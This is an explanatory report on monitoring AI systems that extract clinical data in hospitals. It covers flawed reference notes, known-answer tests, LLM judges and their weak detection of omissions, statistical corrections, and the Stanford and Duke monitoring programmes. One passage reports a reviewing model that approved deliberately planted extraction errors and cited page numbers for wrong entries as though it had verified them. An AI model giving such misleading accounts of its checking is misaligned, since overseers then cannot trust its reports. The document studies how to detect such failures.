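Clinicians' own notes can be a poor reference. When Fox and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark of omissions in AI-written notes, they checked 98 clinician-written reference notes against transcripts of the same simulated consultations. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, one that could change how a reader understood or managed the patient's condition. The British notes averaged 10.7 of these discrepancies each and the American notes 7.1. The most common problem was a missing fact, but some notes recorded a doctor's tentative impression as a firm diagnosis.

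The 100% figure depends on a strict standard applied by a single AI model, and the British notes were brief by design. Even so, a scribe that correctly recorded a fact the doctor had left out would appear to have invented it.

Reference answers produced with the help of software can be just as unreliable. The reference answers in MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes, are based on facts that GPT-4 extracted. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimated that at least 27% of the test-set answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

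A newer model recalculated each score without seeing the original answer. Physicians then calculated 50 of the most disputed scores, mostly without seeing either answer. The physicians agreed with the new answer in 74% of cases and with the original in 20%, so in at least three of the 50 cases neither answer matched the physician's. Always accepting the new answer, or always keeping the original, would have left errors in place.

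A hospital can settle its own mismatches in a similar way:

1. Staff check that both values refer to the same patient, date and definition.
2. A reviewer reads the source documents without seeing either value and enters her own.
3. Staff compare all three values and record whether the system was wrong, the reference was wrong, both were wrong or both were defensible.
4. A second reviewer reads unclear cases, and staff mark a case as unresolved if the documents cannot settle it.

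When an extracted value differs from a second source, both values can be defensible, even for a simple fact. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, the extracted sex differed from the sex in the patient table in 122 admissions. Schwethelm and colleagues reviewed these and found that notes about a patient's gender identity or transition explained most of them.

Reviewers should also read a random sample of the records where the values match, because the comparison misses errors that both sources share. As with records where the system found nothing, a low error rate across many records can still mean many errors. Three errors in a sample of 300 from 9,700 matches would imply about 97 in total.

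### Records with answers fixed in advance

The invented pathology report could be one known-answer test, with N1 as the correct N stage. Others could include a negated finding, a relative's illness, a discontinued drug or a field that should stay empty. Two people should agree on each answer first, since a wrong answer would make a correct system fail. Software can then run all the tests and list every field that differs from the agreed answer.

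Chen and colleagues recommend running such tests before every release, whether it changes the model, the prompt or the list of fields. A version that passes goes through a trial period before full release, and the hospital keeps the old version in case it has to switch back.

These tests can catch accuracy lost when a hospital compresses a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper computers. In the Finnish study, one DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 11.2% after compression to 8 bits. Llama 3.1-70B's fell from 95.3% to 65.1% at 8 bits but only to 92.1% at 4 bits, although 4-bit compression is more severe. The hospital could not have predicted this from the degree of compression, but a test on even 20 records would have revealed either of the 8-bit drops.

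Detecting faults that affect fewer records takes more tests. If a system passes all 50 tests and an update then causes errors in 5% of records of the kinds tested, the chance that at least one test fails is 92%. If the update causes errors in only 1%, the chance is 39%. If the model's answers vary from run to run, staff should repeat each test several times to avoid mistaking chance variation for a fault.

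The hospital also needs to run the tests on a schedule, perhaps every night, because something can change without a planned release. A supplier may update a model that it runs on its own computers, or the pathology department may adopt a new report layout. The test can catch a new layout that cuts off addenda only if the invented report follows the same route as a real one, which means entering it in the pathology system for a fictitious patient. If staff feed a saved text file straight to the model instead, the test will still pass. Staff must mark fictitious patients so that the registry does not count them.

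**Known-answer tests cannot reveal errors on types of record they do not include.** In the Finnish study, one model, Llama-Poro-2-70B, was 92.6% accurate on the shortest quarter of patient records but 6.2% accurate on the longest, which were longer than it could read. A test using only short records would not have revealed this drop in accuracy.

Invented records can also be too tidy. Fox and colleagues used a model to list the facts in each consultation, and tested it on 30 consultations they had written themselves. Three of the lists still had material faults after a round of correction. The other 27 passed their checks, and in those the model found 646 of the 650 facts they had fixed in advance. With the same instructions, 19 of the 57 lists made from recordings of clinicians talking to actors still had material faults after correction. One cause was that the model turned passages garbled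 by speech recognition into definite facts.

A hospital can make its tests more realistic by basing them on errors that clinicians and auditors have confirmed, with identifying details removed. When a clinic introduces a new kind of document, staff should add examples of it to the tests before the system processes it. They should also hide some tests from the people who write the prompts, who might otherwise fix the failures on those records without fixing the fault that caused them.

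## Automated review by a second model

A second language model, called an LLM judge, can review all of the first system's outputs instead of a sample or a fixed set of test records. Judges can often detect when a statement conflicts with its source, but they are much worse at noticing omissions.

### How a judge reviews an output

A hospital gives the judge the source text, the extracted output and an instruction that defines an error. For the invented pathology report, the judge would receive the whole report, the extracted row and a question such as whether the report supports each value. The judge returns a verdict for each field or a score for the whole row, often with a reason.

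Automated review is attractive mainly because it is fast. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge took 22 seconds to assess a summary of a patient's records, while physicians took about ten minutes. At those speeds, 10,000 summaries would take physicians nearly 1,700 hours and the judge about 61. A hospital can also run many copies of the judge at once. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, which proposes a way to check discharge summaries, argues that expert review is too slow and expensive for routine use.

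The judge's scores in the Croxford study also agreed closely with the physicians' scores (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the scores covered nine qualities, such as accuracy and organisation, so this does not show that the judge found the same individual errors as the physicians.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used an LLM judge for a medical task. Where researchers had compared the judge with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied substantially between tasks. The review also lists common biases towards longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text written by a related model. The last bias matters most for extraction, because a hospital might well use models from the same company for both extraction and review.

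### Checking statements against the record

The most favourable evidence comes from VeriFact, a Stanford University system that compares a summary with the patient's record. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, an earlier version of the study, explain how it works:

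1. Software splits the summary into separate statements and the notes in the record into separate facts.
2. For each statement, it searches the record for the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version, and adds the date and type of note.
3. The judge decides whether these facts support the statement, fail to support it or do not address it, and gives a reason.

In one example, a summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The judge rejected this because the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason. A hospital could check extracted data similarly by turning each field into a statement, such as "The N stage is N0".

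*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes 13,070 statements about the hospital stays of 100 patients. The statements came from two summaries for each patient, one written by a clinician and one by a language model. Three clinicians labelled every statement using the patient's notes, and the majority verdict became the reference standard.

The comparison with clinicians is less impressive than it looks. In the 2025 version, the judge agreed with the majority verdict on 92.7% of whole sentences in the AI-written summaries. Clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of shorter, single-fact statements, and the judge agreed with the majority on 88.8% of those. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single colleague.

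**As with human reviewers, overall agreement is a poor measure of how many errors a judge catches.** If the record supported 90% of the statements, a judge that approved everything would score 90%. The three clinicians were also inconsistent about errors. Among statements that at least one of them had marked "not supported", their agreement was only 31% to 34%. A two-to-one split counts as 33%, so all three can rarely have chosen that label for the same statement.

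VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including outdated facts. For the invented patient, its search could return both the N0 in the main report and the N1 in the addendum. The judge would need to identify which came later, but sorting the facts by date did not improve its performance in the 2025 tests. It also agreed with clinicians less often on human-written summaries, partly because these contained information from outside the available notes. If a clinician added something a patient had just told her, the judge could wrongly label it as fabricated.

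### Wrong extractions that a model approved

A test on extracted data from outside medicine had a much less favourable result. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a table of facts that a researcher had extracted from ten academic and policy documents on spatial planning. They then deliberately put errors into the table and asked the model again, telling it to compare the table carefully with the documents.

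The reviewing model detected two of 39 errors. It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and detected none of the entries that the researchers had swapped between columns or documents. It also gave page numbers for many of the wrong entries, as though it had found them in the source. A hospital should therefore not accept a reviewing model's explanation as proof that the model checked the text.

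A current judge with a simpler task would probably do better. The method dates from autumn 2024 and gave the model five documents at a time, along with the study's protocol and a long list of fields. VeriFact, by contrast, has its judge check one statement at a time and supplies the relevant facts. The test still shows that a hospital cannot treat thorough-looking answers as evidence that a judge works.

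### The omission benchmark

VeriFact does not check for omissions. To test whether judges can find them, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of consultation notes. In 298 pairs, one note lacked the main statement of a fact that the other contained. In the other 202, one note had an added or altered statement. The main test used 495 pairs, excluding five from consultations used to develop a prompt.

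The researchers built eight judges, one for each combination of three choices. A judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once, or eight times with the results combined.

Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note lower than its correct version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Results for four of the judges appear below.

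| What the judge checked and how it answered | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omissions | Flagged among notes with an omission | Flagged among complete notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
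| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns matter most in practice because a hospital has only one version of each note. When asked about completeness, the yes-or-no judges flagged far more of the notes with omissions, but also almost a third of the complete notes. The judge with the best paired scores flagged few notes of either kind.

Even for wrong statements, a judge with a high paired score can miss many errors. Fox and colleagues also ran their best design on 300 short clinical texts, about half of which contained an error labelled by physicians. It found 51.3% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but it had no source document to check the texts against.

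The judges probably struggled to detect omissions because an omission leaves no passage to check. Telling one judge to report omissions raised its paired score from 0.51 to 0.56, and software that rewrote the prompts produced no improvement that carried over to new notes. Letting a judge reason at length before answering helped more, raising one design's score from 0.57 to 0.67.

The choice of model also matters. A Gemini judge flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and no more than 4% of complete ones. This detection rate is still low, but the results were better than those of any of the eight original designs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers could not turn off the Gemini model's extra reasoning.

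### Checking one fact at a time

Judges did better when the researchers replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a list of specific facts to look for. One method does this in separate steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. Another step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is present in the note.
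4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

In the other method, a single model lists the facts and checks them within one long answer, then scores the note out of 10. The researchers ran it three times and flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two runs.

| | Separate steps | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 72 of 293 (24.6%) | 108 of 293 (36.9%) |
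| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 3 of 112 (2.7%) | 7 of 112 (6.2%) |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |
| Cost of one review | $0.45 | $0.05 |

The single prompt finds more omissions for less money, but it gives the reviewer only a score, such as 9, so she has to search the whole note for what is missing. The separate steps list the omissions they find, such as a missing drug allergy, so she can go straight to them.

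The list accounts for only part of the improvement. Giving an ordinary judge a similar list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score only from 0.57 to 0.63, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. The final rule also matters, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. In one part of the test, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of notes with omissions, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms.

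Both methods still missed most omissions. They did worst when the note repeated the missing fact in another section: one method flagged none of these 57 notes and the other flagged four. The separate steps also detected added or altered content poorly, so a hospital would need another judge for those errors.

Fact-by-fact checking could suit extraction well, because the list of fields already defines what to look for. For every empty T stage, software could check whether the source report states one. Extracted tables also rarely repeat a fact, and repeated facts are the hardest to check. But Fox and colleagues did not test structured fields, so these advantages are unproven.

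**The cut-offs did not transfer to notes from real products.** The researchers applied both methods to 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error.

| | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| One prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| One prompt, with a new cut-off | 32.2% | 5.2% |

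The commercial notes left out more facts than the benchmark notes, which explains why both kinds of flag became more common. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been genuine omissions that the strict audit missed or rejected. With a new cut-off, the single prompt still did better than the best of the eight original judges, which flagged 29.9% of notes with an omission and 9.8% of the others. The researchers did not adjust the method with separate steps, so it has no proven setting that keeps the false-alarm rate at 10% or less on real notes.

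A hospital that buys a judge model has to set the cut-off using its own records, and it needs people to establish which of those records contain errors.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of flags that are correct depends on both how common errors are and how good the judge is. The table shows the two sets of benchmark results applied to 10,000 notes.

| Method | Notes with an omission | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
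|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 1,000 (10%) | 246 | 243 | 50% |
| Separate steps | 200 (2%) | 49 | 265 | 16% |
| One prompt | 1,000 (10%) | 369 | 558 | 40% |
| One prompt | 200 (2%) | 74 | 608 | 11% |

As an extraction system makes fewer omissions, the second model raises proportionally fewer correct flags but no fewer false alarms, because there are slightly more complete notes to flag by mistake. The second model can therefore seem worse when the extraction system has improved.

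These shares are uncertain because the 2.7% false-alarm rate is based on only three false alarms. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.9% to 7.6%. If omissions affect 10% of notes, from about a quarter to three-quarters of the flags could be correct.

*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, found the same problem in ordinary records. The study compared three ways of proofreading 1,000 radiology reports that no physician had marked as erroneous. The first gave a model the whole report and one prompt. The second used a cheaper model to extract the findings and conclusions first. The third added a separate step in which the main model re-examined each suspected error.

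| | One prompt | Extraction first | Extraction and a separate second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were correct | 6.3% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Model cost per 1,000 reports | $9.72 | $6.85 | $5.57 |

The third method reduced the number of reports reviewers had to read from 192 to 88, while the number of real errors found stayed at 12 to 14 per 1,000. Five out of six flags were still false. Most of these false alarms involved different wording with the same meaning, or discrepancies that the report did not support.

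Physicians checked only the flagged reports, so the study shows how many errors each method found but not how many all three missed. The errors were also in reports written by radiologists. The share of a judge's flags that are correct could be higher or lower on extracted data, depending mainly on how often the extraction system makes mistakes.

### Correcting the judge's count

The share of outputs that a judge flags is not an error rate, since it leaves out the errors the judge missed and includes its false alarms. A hospital can correct for both if it knows the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate:

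**Flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)**

Solving for the true rate gives:

**True rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)**

Suppose the method with separate steps flags 5% of a hospital's notes, and its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same as on the benchmark (24.6% and 2.7%). The share of notes that contain an omission is then (5 − 2.7) ÷ (24.6 − 2.7), or about 10.5%, more than twice the share the judge flagged.

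Reviewers measure the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate by reading a random sample of the hospital's own outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They can also estimate the error rate for that period directly from the sample. The formula is useful in later months for outputs that nobody has reviewed, as long as the judge's performance has not changed.

A small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimated share of notes with an omission. If the false-alarm rate in this example were 0.9% instead of 2.7%, the estimated share would be 17%. If it were 5%, the estimate would be zero. Even if reviewers measured the false-alarm rate on 1,000 complete notes and again found 2.7%, the confidence interval for that rate would be wide enough that the true share of notes with an omission could be from about 5% to 14%.

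Prediction-powered inference is a second way to correct the count. It compares the judge with people on a random sample of the same outputs, then applies the difference to the judge's total:

**True rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (reviewers' rate − judge's rate) in the sample**

Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 notes (5%). Reviewers read a random sample of 400 and find an omission in 44 (11%), while the judge has flagged 24 of the same 400 (6%). The judge's rate in the sample is five percentage points too low, so adding five points to its overall rate gives an estimate of 10%. This is slightly below the reviewers' 11% because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of faulty notes.

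The method's estimate is correct on average even with a poor judge, but saving much work requires a good one. With 400 reviewed notes and a true omission rate of about 10%, the reviewers' estimate alone has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Adding a judge with 24.6% sensitivity and a 2.7% false-alarm rate does not narrow that margin. Versions of the method that give a weak judge less weight would save about a tenth of the reviews. If the judge caught 90% of omissions with the same false-alarm rate, the margin would fall below two points.

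### When the corrections fail

Both corrections assume the reviewers' verdicts are correct. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians working without help found only about half of the omissions in AI summaries. If a hospital's reviewers did no better, both methods would estimate a true rate of 10% as about 5%.

The sample must also represent the outputs the hospital wants to measure, so a set of complaints is unsuitable. It must contain enough errors too, and at an error rate of 2%, reviewers would expect only eight faulty notes in 400.

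A judge's performance can also change between settings, which can make the first formula badly wrong. The method with separate steps flagged 84 of the 261 commercial notes (32%). With the sensitivity and false-alarm rate from the benchmark, the formula estimates that 135% of the notes had an omission, whereas the audit had verified an omission in 33%. A smaller change in performance could produce a wrong but plausible estimate, which would be harder to notice. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem when reviewers check a new sample of the notes in question, but not if staff reuse an old correction after a software update.

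The first formula also becomes unreliable when a judge flags good and bad notes at nearly the same rate. For the best-scoring of the eight original judges, the two rates were 8.3% and 6.5%. The formula divides by the difference between them, 1.8 points, so a one-point change in the flagged share moves the estimate by more than 50 points. Prediction-powered inference would still give a valid estimate, but almost all the information would come from the reviewers.

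Neither correction identifies which notes are faulty. If the judge flags 500 of 10,000 notes and the corrected rate is 10.5%, about 1,050 notes have an omission. At a sensitivity of 24.6%, the judge flagged about 260 of these. The other roughly 790 are among the 9,500 notes it passed.

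## How hospitals combine the methods

Every method of finding errors misses some that another could catch, so a hospital needs several methods and people responsible for acting on the results. Many hospitals have neither. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in US hospitals, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after installing it in 2024. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, most institutions used improvised methods. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that "we weren't monitoring anything" about five years earlier.

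Stanford Health Care and Duke Health have both described their monitoring programmes in detail. The programmes mostly cover chart-search tools, so their error rates may not apply to extraction, but a hospital could organise the monitoring of an extraction system in much the same way.

### What Stanford monitors

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, set out Stanford's framework. For each AI system, staff write a plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. The plan covers three areas:

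- **system integrity**, or whether the software runs and receives the right data;
- **performance**, or whether its outputs are correct;
- **impact**, or whether it still benefits patients and clinicians.

According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the framework by the vendor OwnYourAI, engineers are responsible for integrity, data scientists and clinical informatics staff for performance, and business analysts and managers for impact.

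Stanford applies the framework to ChatEHR, its chart-search tool, which also runs seven "automations". Each applies a fixed instruction to many records, for example to find patients who may be suitable for hospice care, so automations resemble extraction more than chats do.

To monitor integrity, the software logs errors and delays for every job. Shah and colleagues also periodically retrieve some test patients' data again and compare it with the original. This can reveal a missing source or a change in how clinicians document something.

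To monitor performance, staff rerun a set of cases with known answers whenever the language model changes. They also record whether clinicians agree with each recommendation. In a talk about ChatEHR, Keyes said that if clinicians disagree more often, the data science team looks for the cause and corrects it, perhaps by changing the prompt.

Staff monitor impact by measuring what happens after a recommendation. For example, after the hospice automation flagged patients, clinicians confirmed which ones were suitable and referred 20% of those to inpatient hospice care.

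Clinicians' feedback on the hospice automation was 81% positive, but the feedback covers only the patients it flags, not those it misses. According to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, the automation screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients. Staff add clinicians' verdicts to the test cases. If those verdicts all concern flagged patients, the tests will gradually become less representative unless staff also add some patients the automation did not flag.

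### How Stanford estimated errors in summaries

Tests with known answers work for an automation because its task is fixed, but ChatEHR users can ask anything about a patient. Shah and colleagues sorted users' questions into 849 kinds of medical task. Only 10 of the 20 most common matched a task in MedHELM, a collection of medical tests that Stanford had used to help choose its models. The researchers concluded that no set of benchmarks could anticipate every use, so staff also had to study the logs and measure errors in the most common tasks.

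Summaries were the most common request. Shah and colleagues used an adapted version of VeriFact to check the 719 summaries in a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025. The adapted version compared 500-character passages of each summary, rather than separate facts, with up to 200 similar passages from the record, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. A second prompt classified each unsupported claim as a hallucination if nothing in the record corresponded to it, or as an inaccuracy if it contradicted or misrepresented the record.

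The summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies), and half had at most one. In the earlier pilot, 447 summaries averaged 2.49, so performance had changed little.

The judge may have flagged many correct claims. Duke tested a similar method on Scout, its own chart-search tool, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues checked all 187 claims in the outputs for five patients by hand. The record supported 11 of the 17 claims that the judge had marked as unsupported, and all 170 that it had marked as supported.

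If Stanford's judge was wrong as often as the other hospital's, Stanford's summaries averaged about 0.8 unsupported claims each instead of 2.33. But 17 flags are too few for a reliable correction, and the two hospitals used different judges. Like VeriFact, Stanford's method does not count omissions.

A judge that is too strict can still help a hospital compare models if it is equally strict with all of them. Keyes described a monthly report in which GPT-4o mini, an older model, had a much higher hallucination rate than the other two. His team recommended that Stanford stop using the model.

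Users' ratings would probably have revealed this more slowly, because only about 5% of ChatEHR users give feedback. Shah and colleagues also warn that people may check outputs less as they get used to them and recommend tracking how often users open the source documents.

### Two defects in Duke's Scout

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 months of Scout's use, from September 2025 to August 2026, during which 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks. In about 11% of the tasks, users asked Scout to extract specific facts into a form, table or checklist, which is clinical information extraction.

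Scout is supposed to support every claim with a citation. During testing in May 2026, staff found that its evidence retrieval could fail after returning some results. Scout checked for evidence only once, before writing its answer, so it could lose the evidence after the check and still answer. Staff moved the check to immediately before the final answer. They also added two tests that they run before every release to confirm that Scout cannot answer without evidence.

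Clinicians had found the other defect in April, while evaluating a task that drafts discharge summaries. Scout sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such instructions could spot the mistake. Staff changed the prompt so that Scout had to copy medication details word for word and could not calculate doses. They later added the same rule to the general instructions for all Scout tasks.

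Duke found the dose error before releasing the task for clinical use, and no faulty output from the task entered a patient's chart. But hundreds of people were already using Scout for other tasks, and the general rule took effect only by June. Scout could have made similar errors when answering their questions about medication.

Staff found both defects through planned work rather than users' complaints. This supports testing before release but does not show that users' reports are useless. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that other priorities prevented them from keeping a complete record of incidents. Without one, nobody can tell how many errors users reported or whether those reports revealed other defects.

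The evidence failure also led Duke to build a structured form for reporting errors inside Scout. The form replaced informal channels that had become too slow for sorting and prioritising problems as use grew. During the pilot, users could send an email, post in a Microsoft Teams channel or rate an answer from 1 to 5, and they rated only 4.2% of answers. The new form was ready before Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026, but Yeh and colleagues do not say how many errors users reported through it.

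### Tracing and approving saved prompts

Scout users can save a prompt as a "SmartTask" and run it on other patients. Each SmartTask has an identifier, and Scout logs every run with the response, citations and any feedback. If staff find a fault in a SmartTask, they can list everyone who has run it and retrieve what each person saw. Duke also copies prompts and responses to a separate logging system so that staff can verify the records independently.

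Tracing depends on complete records. A separate export of Scout sessions contained 101 fewer users than the task log, and 96 of the missing users had started before the July launch. Staff who relied on the export would have missed about one in nine early users. A log of runs also does not show who later read an output copied into a note.

Duke requires more evidence as a SmartTask reaches more people. The last column below shows the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate if every test case passed.

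| Stage | Users | Evidence required | Possible failure rate after a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks each output | No test |
| Trial | About 1–5 | Over 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least 5 patients | 45% |
| Limited launch | About 6–20 | At least 30 runs evaluated, including for safety; central review | 10% |
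| Duke Approved | All eligible users | Continuing automated checks, with major findings reported to the governance committee | Depends on the checks |

With only five patients, a SmartTask has to succeed on all of them to meet the 85% threshold, because four out of five is 80%. A task that fails for 20% of patients still has a 33% chance of passing. If the same threshold applied to the 30 runs, 26 successes would be enough, and the true failure rate could be as high as 28%. These calculations assume that staff choose patients at random. If they choose simple cases, the true failure rate could be higher. Yeh and colleagues describe the thresholds as pragmatic and acknowledge that nobody has independently validated them.

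The argument for such small tests is that the user reviews every output while few people use the SmartTask. She may know the patient, wrote or chose the prompt, and can open the citations. A fault also affects fewer patients than it would if the whole hospital used the SmartTask. Yeh and colleagues add that restricting who could write prompts had led people to keep them in personal documents, which the hospital could not monitor.

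These are good reasons to allow small-scale use, but the user's review is still not a reliable safeguard. In the Biro experiment, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors planted in drafts, and many users would probably have missed the errors in Scout's plausible dose totals. Small-scale use can also add up to many runs. Users had saved 752 SmartTasks and run them 15,322 times, but only two of the tasks had completed approval for the whole health system. A hospital could keep open access and still have someone other than the user check a random sample of all small-scale runs each month.

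The stages also do not cover most registry work. Only about ten (0.6%) of the 1,714 tasks that users ran for research or registries used a SmartTask. In 43.9%, users reused the same prompt on several patients without saving it as a SmartTask. A hospital that wants to control extraction prompts should therefore check the logs for repeated prompts and require a test once someone has used the same prompt on, for example, 20 patients.

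### What to do after confirming an error

Suppose a reviewer confirms that the system recorded N0 for the woman in the invented pathology report because it ignored the addendum. Correcting only her entry would leave the same error in other patients' records.

To find the affected records, staff use the log to list every report that the faulty version processed and that has an addendum. They run the corrected version on all of these reports. A reviewer then checks the entries that change and a random sample of those that do not, in case the correction failed. Staff should also search for other wording, such as "supplementary report", which some pathologists may use instead of "addendum".

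**Staff correct the entries and anything built on them.** The registry should keep the old value, the new value, the date and the reason for the change. Staff then trace where the old value was used, for example in clinic summaries, referral letters, research tables and published statistics. A researcher may need to repeat an analysis, and the developers of any model trained on the data need to find out whether the errors matter. In the Korean dementia study, heavy corruption of the training data made little difference, but a hospital cannot assume this in every case.

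The hospital should tell the people who relied on the incorrect records. If an error could change a patient's care, as this one could, a clinician should contact the treating team the same day. The team should tell the patient if the error affected her treatment. Researchers and other registries need a list of corrected records, not a general warning that some stages may be wrong. The supplier needs a de-identified example, and an external reporting network can alert other hospitals that use the product.

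Staff should turn the report that exposed the error into a known-answer test. They should also add a few variations, such as a report whose addendum confirms the original stage, so that the system does not learn to change every N0. In the next audit, reviewers should check extra reports with addenda to confirm that the correction works in routine use.

### Staff time and cost

Published figures cover the cost of the language models much better than the cost of the people. Stanford pays about $1,500 a month for the models behind ChatEHR's chat window, or $0.16 per query. Duke spent an estimated $130,898 on models for Scout over the 11 months. The median cost per task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.27 in early August and $0.09 in the 30 days to 23 September.

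These are the costs of running the tools, and neither account includes the staff hours spent on monitoring. Stanford's report thanks 110 people besides its authors, but they worked on many parts of the project. When an audience member asked how to make expert review affordable at scale, Keyes said Stanford can ask the clinicians who use its tools for feedback, but he had no general solution. An extraction system that fills a registry may have no clinical users to ask, so the hospital has to pay for reviewers' time.

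### A monthly plan for a cancer registry

Suppose an extraction system processes 2,000 pathology reports a month and fills six fields from each. It normally makes at least one error in about 2% of reports. The plan below combines the methods and assigns each task to a person or team.

| When | Check | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | Run 50 known-answer tests; compare the number of reports received with the number of rows produced | IT team | Hold new entries until the team explains any failure |
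| Every week | Compare extracted stages with the pathology database | Data manager | An abstractor settles each mismatch from the source |
| Every week | Have an LLM judge review every report, field by field | Abstractor | Read every flagged report |
| Every month | Audit 200 random reports, reading the source first | Abstractor, with a second reader for 50 reports | Investigate if ten or more have an error |
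| At any time | Receive error reports through a link beside each registry entry | Registry manager | Confirm or reject the error within two working days |
| Every month | Review all results together | Registry manager, pathologist, IT lead and safety officer | Continue, restrict the system or return to an earlier version |

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends a similar division of work, with frequent automated screening, human review of flagged cases and periodic human checks of the judge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends extra reviews after incidents, software updates or sudden changes in performance. The extra reviews are essential because an audit of 200 reports a month would take about four months, on average, to detect a doubling of the error rate.

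The next table shows invented results for one month. An abstractor has confirmed each error against the source, and the last column counts reports with at least one error.

| Method | Reports covered | Flagged or reported | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference check | 1,200 with a stage in both databases | 60 | 24 |
| LLM judge | 2,000 | 90 | 20, of which the reference check had found 8 |
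| Users' reports | Unknown | 3 | 2, of which another method had found 1 |
| Random audit | 200 | Not applicable | 6, of which other methods had found 4 |

The first three methods found 37 different faulty reports. The audit found two more among the 196 sampled reports that those methods had not confirmed as faulty. At that rate, about 20 of all 1,963 such reports are faulty. The estimated total is therefore about 57, of which users reported two.

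The estimate is based on only two errors, so the number missed could be anywhere from about 5 to 70. The committee should combine several months of data before judging how well the first three methods work. The six faulty reports in the audit are not alarming by themselves, because a system with a 2% error rate would produce at least six in about one month out of five.

The estimate also depends on drawing the 200 reports from the full log and hiding from the auditor which ones another method has flagged.

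If reading a report and entering six values takes four minutes, the month's work would be:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Random audit of 200 reports | 13.3 |
| Second reading of 50 reports | 3.3 |
| 60 mismatches, 90 judge flags and 3 users' reports | 10.2 |
| Tracing and correcting 39 faulty reports, at 10 minutes each | 6.5 |
| One-hour meeting of four people | 4.0 |
| Total | 37.3 |

That is about a quarter of a full-time job, not including the time to set up the checks, maintain the software or investigate a major fault. At the $120 an hour that Shah and colleagues use for physicians' time, the work would cost about $4,500 a month, though abstractors would probably cost less. The fact-by-fact judges in the omission benchmark cost $0.05 or $0.45 per note, so reviewing 2,000 reports at those prices would cost $100 to $900. The four-minute estimate is a guess, so a hospital should time its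 own reviewers in the first month.

### What a small hospital could run

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that health systems with limited resources struggle with the effort and cost of monitoring. IHI, a US non-profit that works to improve health care, notes that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It recommends that they at least set a schedule, specify what staff must report and decide which results would make them reconsider using a tool.

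For an extraction system, a small hospital could start with four tasks:

- run 20 known-answer tests every week and after any change;
- compare extracted facts with any database it already has;
- audit 60 random reports a month;
- give one person responsibility for error reports and corrections.

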